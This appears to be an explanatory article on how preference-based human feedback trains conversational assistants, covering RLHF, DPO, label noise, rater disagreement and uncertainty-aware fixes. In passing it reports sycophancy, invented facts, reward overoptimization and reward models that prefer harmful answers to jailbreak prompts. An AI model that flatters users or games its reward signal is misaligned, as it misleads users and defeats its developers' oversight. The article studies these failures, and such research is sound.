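# Limitations of preference-based human feedback in training conversational AI: model uncertainty and inconsistent raters

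## How people's comparisons train a conversational assistant

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on people's judgements of its answers. It is one of the steps that turn a model trained only on web text into a conversational assistant. Before these steps, the model continues whatever text it receives, and nothing in its training favours a helpful reply over an evasive or false one. In RLHF, people called raters compare answers that the model has produced, and a second model, the reward model, learns to predict which answers they prefer. Further training then moves the assistant, which papers call the policy, towards answers with a high predicted preference.

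The method's central idea comes from revealed preference theory in economics, which holds that an observer can learn what someone wants from what they choose. Casper, Davies and colleagues (2023), in *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, credit Christiano and colleagues with popularising its present form in 2017. Researchers first applied it to simulated robots and Atari games, then to text summaries. By 2023 RLHF was the main way to fine-tune the most advanced language models, including OpenAI's GPT-4, Anthropic's Claude and Meta's Llama 2-Chat.

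Critics argue that the usual pipeline makes the assistant worse by treating every human judgement as equally reliable and every learned score as certain. Whether they are right depends partly on how the pipeline uses raters' judgements to train the assistant.

### One prompt through the pipeline

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) uses a request for five ideas for regaining enthusiasm for a career to illustrate what OpenAI's customers typed. The paper describes how InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, was trained, and later training pipelines follow the same outline.

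Developers first train the language model to imitate answers that raters have written to a set of prompts, a step called supervised fine-tuning. The InstructGPT data included about 13,000 of these prompts, some written by the raters themselves. The fine-tuned model then answers the career prompt twice. It generates text by drawing randomly from its own predicted probabilities, so the two answers differ. One might be a brisk list and the other a list with a sympathetic opening. A rater reads both and picks one, which is called a preference comparison. To collect comparisons faster, Ouyang and colleagues showed raters four to nine answers at once and asked for a ranking, which yields 6 to 36 pairs per prompt. They did this for about 33,000 prompts.

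Turning picks into scores requires an assumption about how people choose. The usual one is the Bradley–Terry model, which Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, describe as a popular choice. It gives each answer a hidden score, $s_1$ for the first and $s_2$ for the second, and sets the chance that a rater prefers the first at

$$P_{1,2} = \frac{e^{s_1}}{e^{s_1} + e^{s_2}} = \sigma(s_1 - s_2)$$

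Here $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ is the logistic function, which converts any number into a probability. The hidden score $r^*(x,y)$ measures how good answer $y$ is as a reply to prompt $x$. Only the difference between two answers' scores matters, so adding the same amount to every answer's score for a given prompt doesn't change the probabilities. If the scores are equal, each answer has an even chance of being preferred. A difference of 1 gives the higher-scoring answer a 73 percent chance, and a difference of 2 gives it 88 percent.

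Nobody can observe $r^*$, so developers fit an approximation $r_\phi$, the reward model, where $\phi$ stands for its adjustable parameters. In InstructGPT it is a language model of 6 billion parameters with its last layer removed, so that it outputs one number in place of text. Fitting means making the following loss as small as possible:

$$\mathcal{L}_R(\phi) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,\,y_w,\,y_l)\sim \mathcal{D}}\Big[\log \sigma\big(r_\phi(x,y_w) - r_\phi(x,y_l)\big)\Big]$$

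Here $\mathcal{D}$ is the dataset of comparisons, $y_w$ is the answer the rater preferred (the winner), $y_l is the other answer (the loser), and $\mathbb{E}$ denotes the average over the dataset. If the reward model scores the winner 1 higher than the loser, the pair contributes 0.31 to the loss. If it scores the loser 1 higher, the pair contributes 1.31. Training to reduce the loss therefore raises the winner's score relative to the loser's, even if the loser scored higher before.

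In the last stage the assistant answers new prompts, the reward model scores the answers, and a reinforcement learning algorithm (usually proximal policy optimization, or PPO) adjusts the assistant so that high-scoring answers become more likely. Developers seek the parameters $\theta$ that maximise

$$\mathbb{E}_{x\sim\mathcal{D},\;y\sim\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}\big[r_\phi(x,y)\big] \;-\; \beta\,\mathbb{D}_{\mathrm{KL}}\big[\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\,\big\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\big]$$

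$\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ is the probability that the assistant gives answer $y$ to prompt $x$, and $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is the same probability under the reference model, normally the fine-tuned model that training started from. In this formula, $\mathcal{D}$ contains only prompts. The first term is the average score of the assistant's answers. The second is the KL penalty. $\mathbb{D}_{\mathrm{KL}}$, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is the average of $\log(\pi_\theta/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$ over the assistant's own answers, and it is zero when the two models behave identically. A larger coefficient $\beta$ penalizes differences from the reference model more heavily. Meta's *Llama 2* (2023) used 0.01 for the smaller models and 0.005 for the larger ones. At 0.01, the penalty for an answer that has become a hundred times more likely than it was under the reference model is about 0.05 units of reward.

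No rater takes part in this last stage. Ouyang and colleagues ran it on 31,000 prompts without human labels, so the reward model scored each answer by extrapolating from raters' comparisons of other answers, and the assistant was trained on those scores.

### Direct preference optimization

Many developers now skip the separate reward model. Direct preference optimization (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues introduced, rests on a piece of algebra. For any reward $r$, the assistant that maximises the objective above has a known form:

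$$\pi_r(y\mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,\exp\!\Big(\tfrac{1}{\beta}\,r(x,y)\Big)$$

In words, the best assistant takes the reference model's probabilities and multiplies each by a factor that grows with the reward. $Z(x)$ is the sum over all possible answers that makes the probabilities add up to one, and it is far too expensive to compute. Solving for the reward gives $r(x,y) = \beta \log\big(\pi_r(y\mid x)/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\big) + \beta\log Z(x)$. The Bradley–Terry model uses only the difference between two rewards for the same prompt, so the awkward $Z(x)$ term cancels. What remains, for the assistant in training, is $g_\theta(x,y) = \beta\log\big(\pi_\theta(y\mid x)/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\big)$, which measures how much likelier answer $y$ has become than it was under the reference model. Putting $g_\theta$ where the reward model's score used to stand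 gives a loss on the assistant itself:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}}(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{D}}\Big[\log\sigma\big(g_\theta(x,y_w) - g_\theta(x,y_l)\big)\Big]$$

The other symbols keep their meanings, and the average is again over the dataset of comparisons. Each training step makes the preferred answer more likely and the rejected one less likely, with larger steps for pairs the assistant currently ranks wrongly. The KL penalty enters through the reference model, as *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) explains, and has no separate term. Rafailov and colleagues tested DPO on controlling sentiment, summarising text and single-turn dialogue, with models of up to 6 billion parameters, and found it at least as effective as existing methods, including PPO-based RLHF.

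The critique still largely applies to DPO, which keeps the Bradley–Terry assumption and uses the same records of prompt, winner and loser. DPO therefore lacks any information those records omit. It also removes the separate score to which a developer could attach a margin of error.

### What comparisons add to written examples

Developers could in principle train an assistant on written examples alone. One reason to add comparisons is that judging answers is easier than writing them. In the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert calls this one of the core intuitions for why preference data works so well: someone who could not write a good sonnet or a good piece of code may still recognise the better of two. The other reason is that the loss function for written examples only raises the probability of the text they contain, whereas a comparison also identifies an answer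 that the model produces and should produce less often.

The historical evidence for training on people's comparisons comes from InstructGPT. Raters preferred the answers of a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to those of GPT-3, which had 175 billion parameters but no such training. At equal size, they preferred InstructGPT 85 percent of the time, or 71 percent when GPT-3's prompt included worked examples. These figures don't isolate the effect of the comparisons, because InstructGPT was also trained on written example answers. Raters preferred InstructGPT 73 percent of the time over a 175-billion-parameter baseline trained only on the example answers, which is a cleaner measure of what the comparisons and reinforcement learning contributed.

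InstructGPT also made things up less often than GPT-3 on tasks such as summarising, where an answer should contain nothing beyond the source text. It did so in 21 percent of cases, against 41 percent for GPT-3. But performance fell on several standard tests of reading comprehension and translation, and Ouyang and colleagues had to mix ordinary text prediction back into the training to limit the decline.

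The gains were also measured mainly by raters' preferences. To check that they did not depend on the raters who supplied the training data, Ouyang and colleagues hired a separate group, who preferred InstructGPT at about the same rate. They also trained reward models on four-fifths of their raters and tested them on the rest. Accuracy was 69.6 percent for the unfamiliar raters and 72.4 percent for the familiar ones, so the reward models had learned something that these raters shared. Ouyang and colleagues stated, however, that the procedure aligned the assistant with a specific group, mostly their raters and researchers, and that more work was needed on how it performs where people disagree. Anyone who argues that crude handling of judgements ruins an assistant has to explain the large improvement it produced here.

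### What the training record leaves out

If five raters compare the two answers to the career prompt, three might prefer the list and two the sympathetic version. On another prompt, all five might agree. If developers take the majority vote, both pairs enter the dataset as one winner and one loser, and both affect the reward model equally. If developers keep all five votes, the loss for the first pair is smallest at a score gap of $\log(3/2)$, about 0.41, which corresponds to a 60 percent chance of preferring the list. The loss for the unanimous pair keeps falling as the gap widens, so training widens the gap until other data limit it. When only one rater judges each pair, developers can't tell how a group of raters would have split.

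Aggregating many votes recovers some of this information. If single votes on thousands of similar pairs favour lists 60 percent of the time, the fitted Bradley–Terry gap settles near 0.41. But an average cannot distinguish raters who are all indifferent between two answers from raters who form two equal camps with strong and opposite tastes. Indifferent raters choose more or less at random, so both groups produce an even split and a gap of zero.

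Telling the camps apart would require knowing who cast which vote, and the loss functions above have no variable for the rater. Casper and colleagues make this single-rater assumption explicit in their formal account of RLHF, where they write each piece of feedback as $y_i = f(\mathcal{H}, x_i, \epsilon_i)$. Here $x_i$ is the material shown, $y_i$ is the resulting feedback, $\mathcal{H}$ is a single human with consistent desires, and $\epsilon_i$ is random noise. Any difference between two raters must therefore count as noise. Casper and colleagues say that researchers often model feedback this way, but that the formula fails to match reality in several ways.

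The strength of a preference can also be lost. Lambert describes an interface with an eight-point scale, from strong preference for one answer to strong preference for the other, whose ratings developers then reduced to a binary signal for the reward model. Comparisons also leave out absolute quality, since they show only which answer is better. In the Llama 2 safety data, both answers were unsafe in 35 percent of the comparisons, but one of them was still recorded as preferred.

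The reward model gives each answer a single number, which doesn't show how much training data supports it. An answer about careers, a topic on which the model was trained on thousands of comparisons, can receive the same score of 1.7 as an answer about maritime insurance, for which it may have had none.

### Kinds of uncertainty

Statisticians distinguish two kinds of uncertainty, and both apply here. Epistemic uncertainty comes from having too little data, as with the maritime insurance score, and more data would reduce it. Aleatoric uncertainty is variation in the judgements themselves, which more data of the same kind would not remove. If raters really do split 60 to 40 over the list, more votes would only measure that split more precisely.

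Raters' judgements vary for two reasons that call for different treatment. One is label noise, which comes from tired or hurried choices that a rater would take back on careful reflection. The other is genuine disagreement, which remains after everyone has reflected carefully. A developer would want to remove label noise, but removing genuine disagreement means choosing whose preferences count.

A Bradley–Terry probability can represent this kind of variation, but not epistemic uncertainty. A predicted 50 percent may mean that raters split evenly over such pairs or that the reward model was not trained on any similar pairs. In any case, the reinforcement learning stage uses only the score, not the probability.

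Researchers use "model uncertainty" in two senses. It can mean the reward model's uncertainty about what people prefer, or the assistant's uncertainty about whether its own answer is true, which users notice as hedging or misplaced confidence. A reward model might predict with near certainty that raters will like a false answer. The formulas above include no term for truth, so whether preference training leaves an assistant over- or underconfident depends on what raters reward.

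### The critique as two claims

The objection to the usual pipeline is that it ignores uncertainty and differences between raters, and that this makes the assistant worse. These two claims need different evidence, because a pipeline could ignore this information without making the assistant worse if the information matters little in practice.

Casper and colleagues wrote the most general version of the critique. They sort the problems of RLHF by stage (feedback, reward model, assistant) and by whether they are tractable or fundamental. Better practice within RLHF could address the tractable problems, while the fundamental ones would need another method or further safety measures to compensate. They class raters' careless errors as tractable, even though payment per item gives raters a reason to hurry. The fundamental problems include the difficulty of judging answers to hard questions, which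 persists even when raters have unlimited time, and the fact that a persuasive answer can win approval it does not deserve. They concede that the distinction between tractable and fundamental problems is not sharp.

Their account addresses the descriptive claim directly, since it sets out the single-human assumption in symbols. They are more cautious about the causal claim. They list failings that deployed assistants showed despite RLHF, such as invented facts and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear), but they write that it is unclear to what extent RLHF causes sycophancy. The fact that a failing persists after RLHF does not show that RLHF caused it.

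### Safeguards in published pipelines

The descriptive claim is too strong if taken literally. Published pipelines include several measures against unreliable labels and scores, though most of them are outside the reward model.

The KL penalty is the most common safeguard. Rafailov and colleagues explain that it keeps the assistant close to text on which the reward model is accurate, and Ouyang and colleagues added it to limit reward overoptimization, in which the score keeps rising while real quality falls. In effect, the penalty uses distance from the reference model as a rough proxy for epistemic uncertainty. It is rough partly because one value of $\beta$ applies to every prompt, so the penalty is no stricter for maritime insurance than for careers. An answer can also be likely under the reference model but fall in a region that few comparisons cover.

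Meta's researchers addressed the same problem by collecting new comparisons in weekly batches, using the latest version of the assistant. They had found that a reward model's accuracy can degrade quickly once the assistant's answers drift from those in the training set. Collecting new comparisons reduces epistemic uncertainty, but it is expensive, and Meta gathered more than 1.4 million of them.

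To reduce label noise, Ouyang and colleagues hired about 40 contractors who had done well on a screening test, wrote detailed instructions, answered questions in a shared chat room and told raters to skip prompts whose purpose was very unclear. Casper and colleagues point out that OpenAI selected raters partly for agreement with its researchers' judgements. Such screening removes careless raters, but it can also remove careful ones who disagree with the researchers.

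In published work, researchers also have several people label the same material, mainly to measure how often they agree. Ouyang and colleagues report that their raters agreed about 73 percent of the time, but their loss function has no term for that agreement.

The closest approach to using a rater's confidence directly is in *Llama 2*. Raters marked each choice as significantly better, better, slightly better, or negligibly better/unsure. The researchers converted the choices to binary labels but then added a margin to the loss:

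$$\mathcal{L} = -\log\sigma\big(r_\phi(x,y_w) - r_\phi(x,y_l) - m\big)$$

The margin $m$ sets how far apart the two answers' scores should be. It is large when the rater saw a clear difference and small when the answers were close. Adding the margin improved the accuracy of the helpfulness reward model, especially on pairs that were easy to separate. On Meta's helpfulness test set, that model matched the rater's choice in 80.7 percent of the "significantly better" pairs but only 54.7 percent of the "negligibly better" ones, slightly above the 50 percent expected by chance. Even when a rater voted "unsure", the pair entered training with one answer labeled the winner and the other the loser.

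Meta later removed the margin because, according to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), improvements diminished as the data grew. The company still filtered out pairs with similar answers, and for some prompts it had raters edit the winning answer to produce a third that ranked above both. The removal is weak evidence against the critics, since a developer with a great deal of data found that information about the strength of preference added little. But this finding concerns only one way of using that information, not who the raters were or how much they disagreed.

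In these published pipelines, the loss does not account for who the rater is, a label's weight does not depend on whether raters agree, and the score has no error estimate. Developers manage the resulting risks mainly by hiring raters carefully, collecting new data often, and applying a uniform constraint on how far training can change the assistant.

### What developers disclose about current assistants

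It is hard to establish how far this describes the assistants people use in 2026. Developers now use other signals alongside human comparisons. In AI feedback, a language model makes the comparisons, and sometimes people contribute only a written rubric. In mathematics or precise instruction-following, a program can check the answer, so no rater has to judge it. Lambert writes that the balance between human and AI preference data in the latest models is unknown, and that as of 2026 no open model has come with both fully open human preference data and an account of how its developers collected it.

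Anthropic discloses the most on this point. Its system card for Claude Opus 4.5 (a system card is the report on training and safety tests that a developer issues with a model) names both RLHF and reinforcement learning from AI feedback, and describes paying crowd workers for "preference selection". ConductAtlas, a site that catalogues companies' policy clauses, reproduces almost the same passage from the card for the later Claude Opus 4.8. For Claude Opus 5, Anthropic's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026), a disclosure for the European market, lists "prompts and preference data used during reinforcement learning" but doesn't specify whether people or models supplied the preferences. It adds that Anthropic may train on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down feedback.

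OpenAI gives less detail. The short training section of its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) mentions diverse datasets and reinforcement learning that teaches the model to reason, but not human comparisons. Its *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) covers user interactions, synthetic data and material that OpenAI and its vendors create, including work by experienced professionals. That last category could include preference labels, or OpenAI may no longer rely on them much.

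Neither company gives, in its training section or European summary, a figure for how many raters judge each pair, a rule for settling disagreements, or any indication of whether a reward model estimates its own error. Whether the descriptive claim is true of a commercial assistant depends on these facts. Casper and colleagues argued in 2023 that companies using RLHF should disclose more about how they train, so that outsiders could audit the process.

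## What theory says is lost when uncertainty and rater differences are ignored

Researchers can calculate, under stated assumptions, what a training pipeline would lose by ignoring uncertainty and rater disagreement, even without details of how developers train current assistants. The loss depends on the kind of error. Random mistakes in the labels do surprisingly little harm, but mistakes that favour one kind of answer, differences between raters, and heavy optimization against uncertain scores can each lead training to the wrong result.

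### Random label errors

Suppose 80 percent of raters would prefer answer A to answer B on careful reflection, and that inattention then flips a quarter of all labels at random. The observed votes for A consist of the A votes that survive and the B votes that flip, which comes to 0.75 × 0.8 + 0.25 × 0.2, or 65 percent. If $p$ is the true share and $\epsilon$ the flip rate, the observed share is

$$\tilde p = (1-\epsilon)\,p + \epsilon\,(1-p) = \tfrac12 + (1-2\epsilon)\big(p - \tfrac12\big)$$

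Flips therefore multiply the distance from an even split by $1-2\epsilon$, which is one half in this example. As long as fewer than half the labels flip, A still leads, but by less.

Score differences also shrink. Wills, Li and colleagues (2026) prove in *Statistical Learning Theory for Direct Preference Optimization* that, with unlimited data and a model that can fit any pattern of preferences, the score difference that minimizes the loss is the log-odds of the observed share, $\log\big(\tilde p/(1-\tilde p)\big)$. For A and B, the log-odds fall from 1.39 to 0.62.

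Whether this matters depends on how evenly the scores shrink. The best assistant under the RLHF objective depends on the reward divided by the KL coefficient $\beta$, so halving every score has the same effect as doubling $\beta$. A developer who tunes $\beta$ by trying out the resulting assistants would correct for uniform shrinkage without knowing it. But strong preferences shrink proportionally more than weak ones. With a quarter of the labels flipped, the log-odds of a 55 percent preference fall by half, from 0.20 to 0.10, while those of a 99 percent preference fall from 4.60 to 1.07. No observed share can exceed 75 percent, so clear and overwhelming preferences produce similar shares.

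Random errors also make each label less informative. If errors halve A's lead over B, developers need roughly four times as many labels to detect it with the same confidence. In general, the number of labels needed grows with $1/(1-2\epsilon)^2$, where $\epsilon$ is the probability that a label is flipped.

*How Well Can Preference Optimization Generalize Under Noisy Feedback?* (Im and Li, 2025) proves a version of this for limited data and limited training, covering a family of methods that includes DPO. In the proof, each prompt is a point on a high-dimensional sphere, which is close to how the last layer of a Llama model represents text. Prompts come in two types that cluster around different directions, and each type has a different token (a word or piece of a word) as its preferred answer. Training stops after a limited number of steps, as it usually does in practice, before the loss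 reaches its minimum.

Under these conditions, and if the two directions are far enough apart, the guarantee holds with high probability for any flip rate up to

$$\epsilon \le \tfrac12 - K\,\frac{2+\gamma}{\gamma}\sqrt{\frac{\log N}{N}}$$

where $N$ is the number of comparisons, $\gamma$ measures how tightly each type of prompt clusters, and $K$ is a constant. The share of new comparisons that the trained model ranks wrongly is then at most

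$$c\,\exp\!\Big(-\frac{d\,\gamma^2}{5(2+\gamma)}\Big)$$

with $d$ the number of dimensions and $c$ another constant. As the dataset grows, the tolerable flip rate approaches one half. How reassuring the bound is depends heavily on the clustering. With 512 dimensions and $\gamma = 1$, the exponential factor is about $10^{-15}$. With $\gamma = 1/8$ it is 0.47, which guarantees almost nothing. The same pattern appeared when Im and Li fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on statements about an AI system's behaviour and flipped some of the labels. Accuracy held up to higher flip rates on the topic where the model's representations of the two types of statement were further apart.

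Im and Li also analyse errors that occur mostly when two answers are close in quality. A rater picks the better answer with probability $\sigma(\Delta r^*/\omega)$, where $\Delta r^*$ is the true difference in reward and a larger $\omega$ means more random choices. Essentially the same guarantee applies. This noise divides every log-odds by $\omega$, so the scores do shrink evenly and a smaller $\beta$ would fully compensate.

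### Errors that favour one kind of answer

The reassuring algebra holds only if flips in both directions are equally likely. Suppose A is short and correct, B is long and wrong, and 80 percent of raters would choose A on reflection. Half of those raters skim the answers, mistake length for quality and pick B, while nobody makes the opposite mistake. A's observed share is then 0.8 × 0.5, or 40 percent, which gives it log-odds of −0.41, so the reward model learns that B is better.

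In this dataset, 40 percent of the labels are wrong. If the same share of labels had been flipped at random, A would still have led with 56 percent, so the error rate alone doesn't determine whether training learns the correct order. The order reverses once more than three-eighths of A's supporters switch, which requires just over 30 percent of the labels to be wrong.

More data of the same kind makes this problem worse, because the reward model becomes more confident in the wrong ranking. An estimate of epistemic uncertainty would not reveal the error, since data may be plentiful. To catch it, a developer would need labels from more careful raters or an independent check of the answers.

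Im and Li's theorem doesn't cover raters who consistently favour longer answers. They remark that if some labels are more likely to flip than others, the theorem should still apply with the average flip rate, but the flips would still have to be independent of which answer is better. They also expect higher risk if an adversary chose which labels to corrupt. Raters who favour length aren't adversaries, but their errors are similarly concentrated where they do damage.

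*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) gives a more general condition under which noise is harmless. It uses "hidden context" to mean anything that influences a rater's choice but is not an input to the reward model, such as who the rater is, how tired they are or how they interpret the instructions. An answer's value in a given context is its average value across contexts plus a deviation. If the deviations are independent and follow the same distribution for every answer, then under mild conditions the learned scores rank answers by their average value. This guarantee does not hold if the deviations are larger for some answers than for others.

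### Pooling raters who want different things

Hidden context also includes genuine disagreement among raters. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that when a single set of scores is fitted to everyone's comparisons, the scores rank answers by the average share of votes each one wins against the alternatives. This is equivalent to the Borda count, a voting rule in which a candidate earns points for every rival ranked below it.

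Their proof assumes unlimited data, comparisons spread evenly over all pairs, and a model that can give each answer any score, with a small penalty that keeps the scores finite. The reason is visible in the loss function. Leaving aside the small penalty, the loss is at its minimum when, for every answer $a$,

$$\sum_{b \neq a} \sigma(s_a - s_b) = \sum_{b \neq a} P(a \succ b)$$

Here $s_a$ is the score of answer $a$, and $P(a \succ b)$ is the observed share of raters who prefer $a$ to $b$. The left side sums the win rates the model predicts for $a$, and the right side sums the observed win rates. An answer with a higher observed total must have a higher score to satisfy the equation.

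Ignoring differences between raters can overrule a majority. Suppose 60 percent of raters rank three answers A, B, C from best to worst, and the other 40 percent rank them B, C, A.

| Answer | Votes against A | Votes against B | Votes against C | Average win rate | Fitted score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 60% | 60% | 60% | 0 |
| B | 40% | – | 100% | 70% | 0.31 |
| C | 40% | 0% | – | 20% | −1.24 |

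A beats each of the others with 60 percent of the vote, but B gets the highest score because every rater places B above C. The reward model would predict from these scores that 42 percent of raters prefer A to B, although 60 percent do. No rater made a mistake, and more comparisons would not change the result.

B is a defensible choice because every rater puts it first or second, while 40 percent put A last. The objection is that nobody decided to favour compromise answers over majority favourites, and that the outcome depends on details that developers rarely think of as choices. Without C, A leads B by 0.41. Adding C, which no rater ranks first, puts B ahead by 0.31. In a real pipeline, the comparison set contains whatever alternatives the model happened to generate. The order can also change if raters compare some pairs more often than others.

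Comparisons also don't record how much people care. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a college admissions chatbot whose users are mostly from high-income families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students. Suppose, for illustration, that the information is worth 20 to each low-income student and wastes time worth 1 to everyone else. If 20 percent of users are low-income, the information is worth 3.2 per user on average, but it loses 80 percent of its comparisons with other content, so training would make the chatbot mention it less.

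Siththaranjan and colleagues show that this is a limit of the data. Even with unlimited votes, no method that receives only the outcomes of comparisons, without the hidden context, can always rank answers by average value. They add that giving less weight to extreme preferences can be good or bad. It hurts students who badly need the grant, but it also limits the influence of a small group with dangerous tastes.

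Their synthetic test shows how strong the effect can be when some answers are harder to judge than others. Each answer has an average value between 0 and 1. Below 0.8, every rater sees the true value. From 0.8 upwards, the hidden context makes the answer look either twice as good as it is or worthless, with equal probability. The learned scores followed each answer's average win rate rather than its average value. By their definition, the answer with an average value of 1 has the same win rate as the one at 0.45, and answers just below 0.8 have the highest win rates. A reward model trained this way would favour answers whose quality raters agree on over better answers on which they disagree.

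Raters can also gain by misreporting their preferences under voting rules of this kind. If the 60 percent group in the table reported A, C, B instead of its true ranking, B's average win rate would fall to 40 percent and A would come first. Paid raters usually have little stake in the result, so misreporting matters more for feedback from users who want to change how an assistant behaves.

Siththaranjan and colleagues also used real comparisons to measure what is lost by pooling. They trained reward models on a public Anthropic dataset in which some raters judged helpfulness and others judged harmlessness, then tested them on jailbreak prompts, which are written to trick an assistant into a harmful answer. A reward model trained only on harmlessness labels scored the harmful answer above the safe one for 3.7 percent of these prompts. A model trained on both kinds of label, without information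 about which was which, did so for 25.1 percent. But pooling also had a benefit, because the harmlessness-only model's accuracy on helpfulness comparisons was no better than chance.

As a remedy, they trained reward models to output a distribution of scores, which widens where raters' judgements conflict. Ranking answers by the low end of the distribution cut the 25.1 percent to 13.4 percent in the better of two versions, while accuracy on helpfulness fell only from 68.2 to 66.2 percent. These tests show how reward models rank prepared answers, not how an assistant trained on those rankings would behave.

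### Choosing the highest of many uncertain scores

Even when a reward model's errors are unbiased, an optimizer that searches for high scores tends to select answers the model overrates. If 16 equally good answers are scored with independent, normally distributed errors with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, the highest score goes to the answer with the largest positive error. That score is 1.77 too high on average. The average overestimate rises to 2.51 with 100 answers and 3.24 with 1,000.

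Reinforcement learning makes high-scoring answers more likely, so its effect is similar to picking the best answer from a fixed list. If the errors in the scores are normal with variance $v$ under the reference model and unrelated to quality, the assistant that maximises the RLHF objective produces answers whose scores are too high by $v/\beta$ on average. With $v = 1$ and $\beta = 0.5$, the scores are too high by 2 on average. A weaker KL penalty (a smaller $\beta$) allows more selection and so increases the overestimate.

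An answer with an inflated score can still be a good choice. In the first example, all 16 answers were equally good, so picking the one with the highest score lost nothing. Suppose instead that true quality also varies between answers, with a standard deviation of 1. The top score among 16 is then about 2.50 above average. Half of that is error, so the chosen answer is 1.25 better than average, compared with 1.77 for a perfect judge. When every score is equally uncertain, the answer with the highest score is still the best guess. An error shared by all the answers matters even less, because it leaves their ranking unchanged.

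Ignoring uncertainty does serious harm when some scores are much less certain than others. In one hypothetical case, a reward model scores one answer in a familiar style and 16 in an unfamiliar style. The familiar answer has a true quality of 1, which the model scores exactly. The unfamiliar answers have a true quality of 0, and their scores have errors with a standard deviation of 1. About 94 percent of the time, at least one unfamiliar answer scores above 1, so the optimizer picks a worse answer. This is a simple model of reward overoptimization when scores carry no error estimate.

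The obvious fix is to subtract a margin from each score that grows with the uncertainty. If the margin is two standard deviations, an unfamiliar answer needs a score above 3 to win, and the chance that any of the 16 scores that high is about 2 percent. But a truly excellent unfamiliar answer would usually lose as well.

### Optimizing a lower confidence bound

Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023), in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, prove a theorem about this fix. They assume that the true reward is $r(x,y) = w^\top\phi(x,y)$, a weighted sum of fixed, known features $\phi$, so only the weights $w$ have to be learned. For a language model, this corresponds to freezing everything except the last layer. They also assume that raters choose according to the Bradley–Terry model with one set of true weights, so their result covers epistemic uncertainty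 but not genuine disagreement between raters.

Fitting the weights in the usual way gives an estimate $\hat w$. It is accurate for combinations of features that raters have compared often and unreliable for the rest. Zhu and colleagues therefore judge an assistant $\pi$ by a pessimistic estimate of its value:

$$\hat J(\pi) = \hat w^\top z_\pi \;-\; f\,\sqrt{z_\pi^\top\,(\Sigma+\lambda I)^{-1}\,z_\pi}$$

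The vector $z_\pi$ contains the average features of the assistant's answers, measured from a fixed reference point because comparisons reveal only differences. The first term is the ordinary estimate. In the second term, $\Sigma$ summarises which feature differences the comparisons cover, $\lambda$ is a small number that keeps the matrix invertible, and $f$ shrinks roughly in proportion to one over the square root of the number of comparisons. The square root in this term is small when $z_\pi$ points in a direction that the data cover well and large when it doesn't. The result is a lower confidence bound, which the true value exceeds with high probability.

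Maximising this bound keeps the loss small whenever the data cover the best assistant's answers well, however poorly they cover everything else. With high probability, the chosen assistant is at least as good as its own lower bound. That bound is at least as high as the best assistant's lower bound, since the procedure picks the maximum. The best assistant's lower bound is below its true value by at most twice the uncertainty term, so the loss is no larger than that, and the term is small when the best assistant's answers are well covered. Without pessimism, one badly covered answer can be enough to ruin the result.

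Zhu and colleagues prove this with an example of four answers. The reward depends on two features, a bad one with a true weight of −1 and a good one with a true weight of 0.1. The first answer has both features, the second only the bad one, the third neither, and the fourth only the good one. Their rewards are −0.9, −1, 0 and 0.1, so the fourth is best. All but one of the comparisons in the dataset are between the first two answers. The other is between the second and the third, and it is the only evidence about the bad feature.

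There is a 27 percent chance that the rater in that comparison picks the worse answer. If that happens, the fitted model treats the bad feature as good, and the optimizer picks one of the two worst answers. The expected loss stays above 0.1 no matter how many comparisons between the first two answers developers add (the proof covers more than 500 comparisons). The pessimistic method avoids the first two answers because only one vote supports the feature they share, and its loss shrinks towards zero as data are added.

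The example is deliberately extreme, since a developer would not normally spend all but one comparison on the same pair. But real datasets do have gaps, and an optimizer searches through far more than four answers. Zhu and colleagues also find that InstructGPT's practice of splitting rankings into pairs still recovers the right weights, although it uses the data less efficiently than fitting whole rankings. Their analysis also gives a theoretical reason for the KL penalty, which is itself a form of pessimism.

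### DPO with one label per pair

DPO has no separate score from which to subtract a margin, and it has an additional problem when each pair gets only one label. In *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences*, Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2024) consider a pair in which 80 percent of people prefer A to B. If developers collect one label, the observed share preferring A is either 100 percent or 0 percent. With three labels, all three still agree about half the time.

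If the assistant can fit each pair separately, minimising the DPO loss gives

$$\frac{\pi(A)}{\pi(B)} = \frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(A)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(B)}\left(\frac{\hat p}{1-\hat p}\right)^{1/\beta}$$

where $\hat p$ is the observed share for A. At $\beta = 1$, an observed share of 80 percent makes A four times as likely relative to B as it was before training. A share of 100 percent makes the ratio infinite, so the probability of B goes to zero. Raising $\beta$ doesn't help, because infinity raised to any positive power is still infinite. The KL penalty thus stops working exactly where the evidence is thinnest. And in the 20 percent of cases where the single rater belongs to the minority, the answer that training eliminates is the one most people prefer.

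In principle RLHF has the same flaw, because fitting unanimous labels perfectly also requires an infinite gap between two reward scores. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues argue that RLHF suffers less from it in practice. Developers regularise the reward model, which keeps its scores finite, so the KL penalty can still hold the trained model close to its starting point. DPO loses this protection because it skips the reward model. They base this argument on common practice, not a theorem, and note that developers can limit the damage to DPO by stopping training early.

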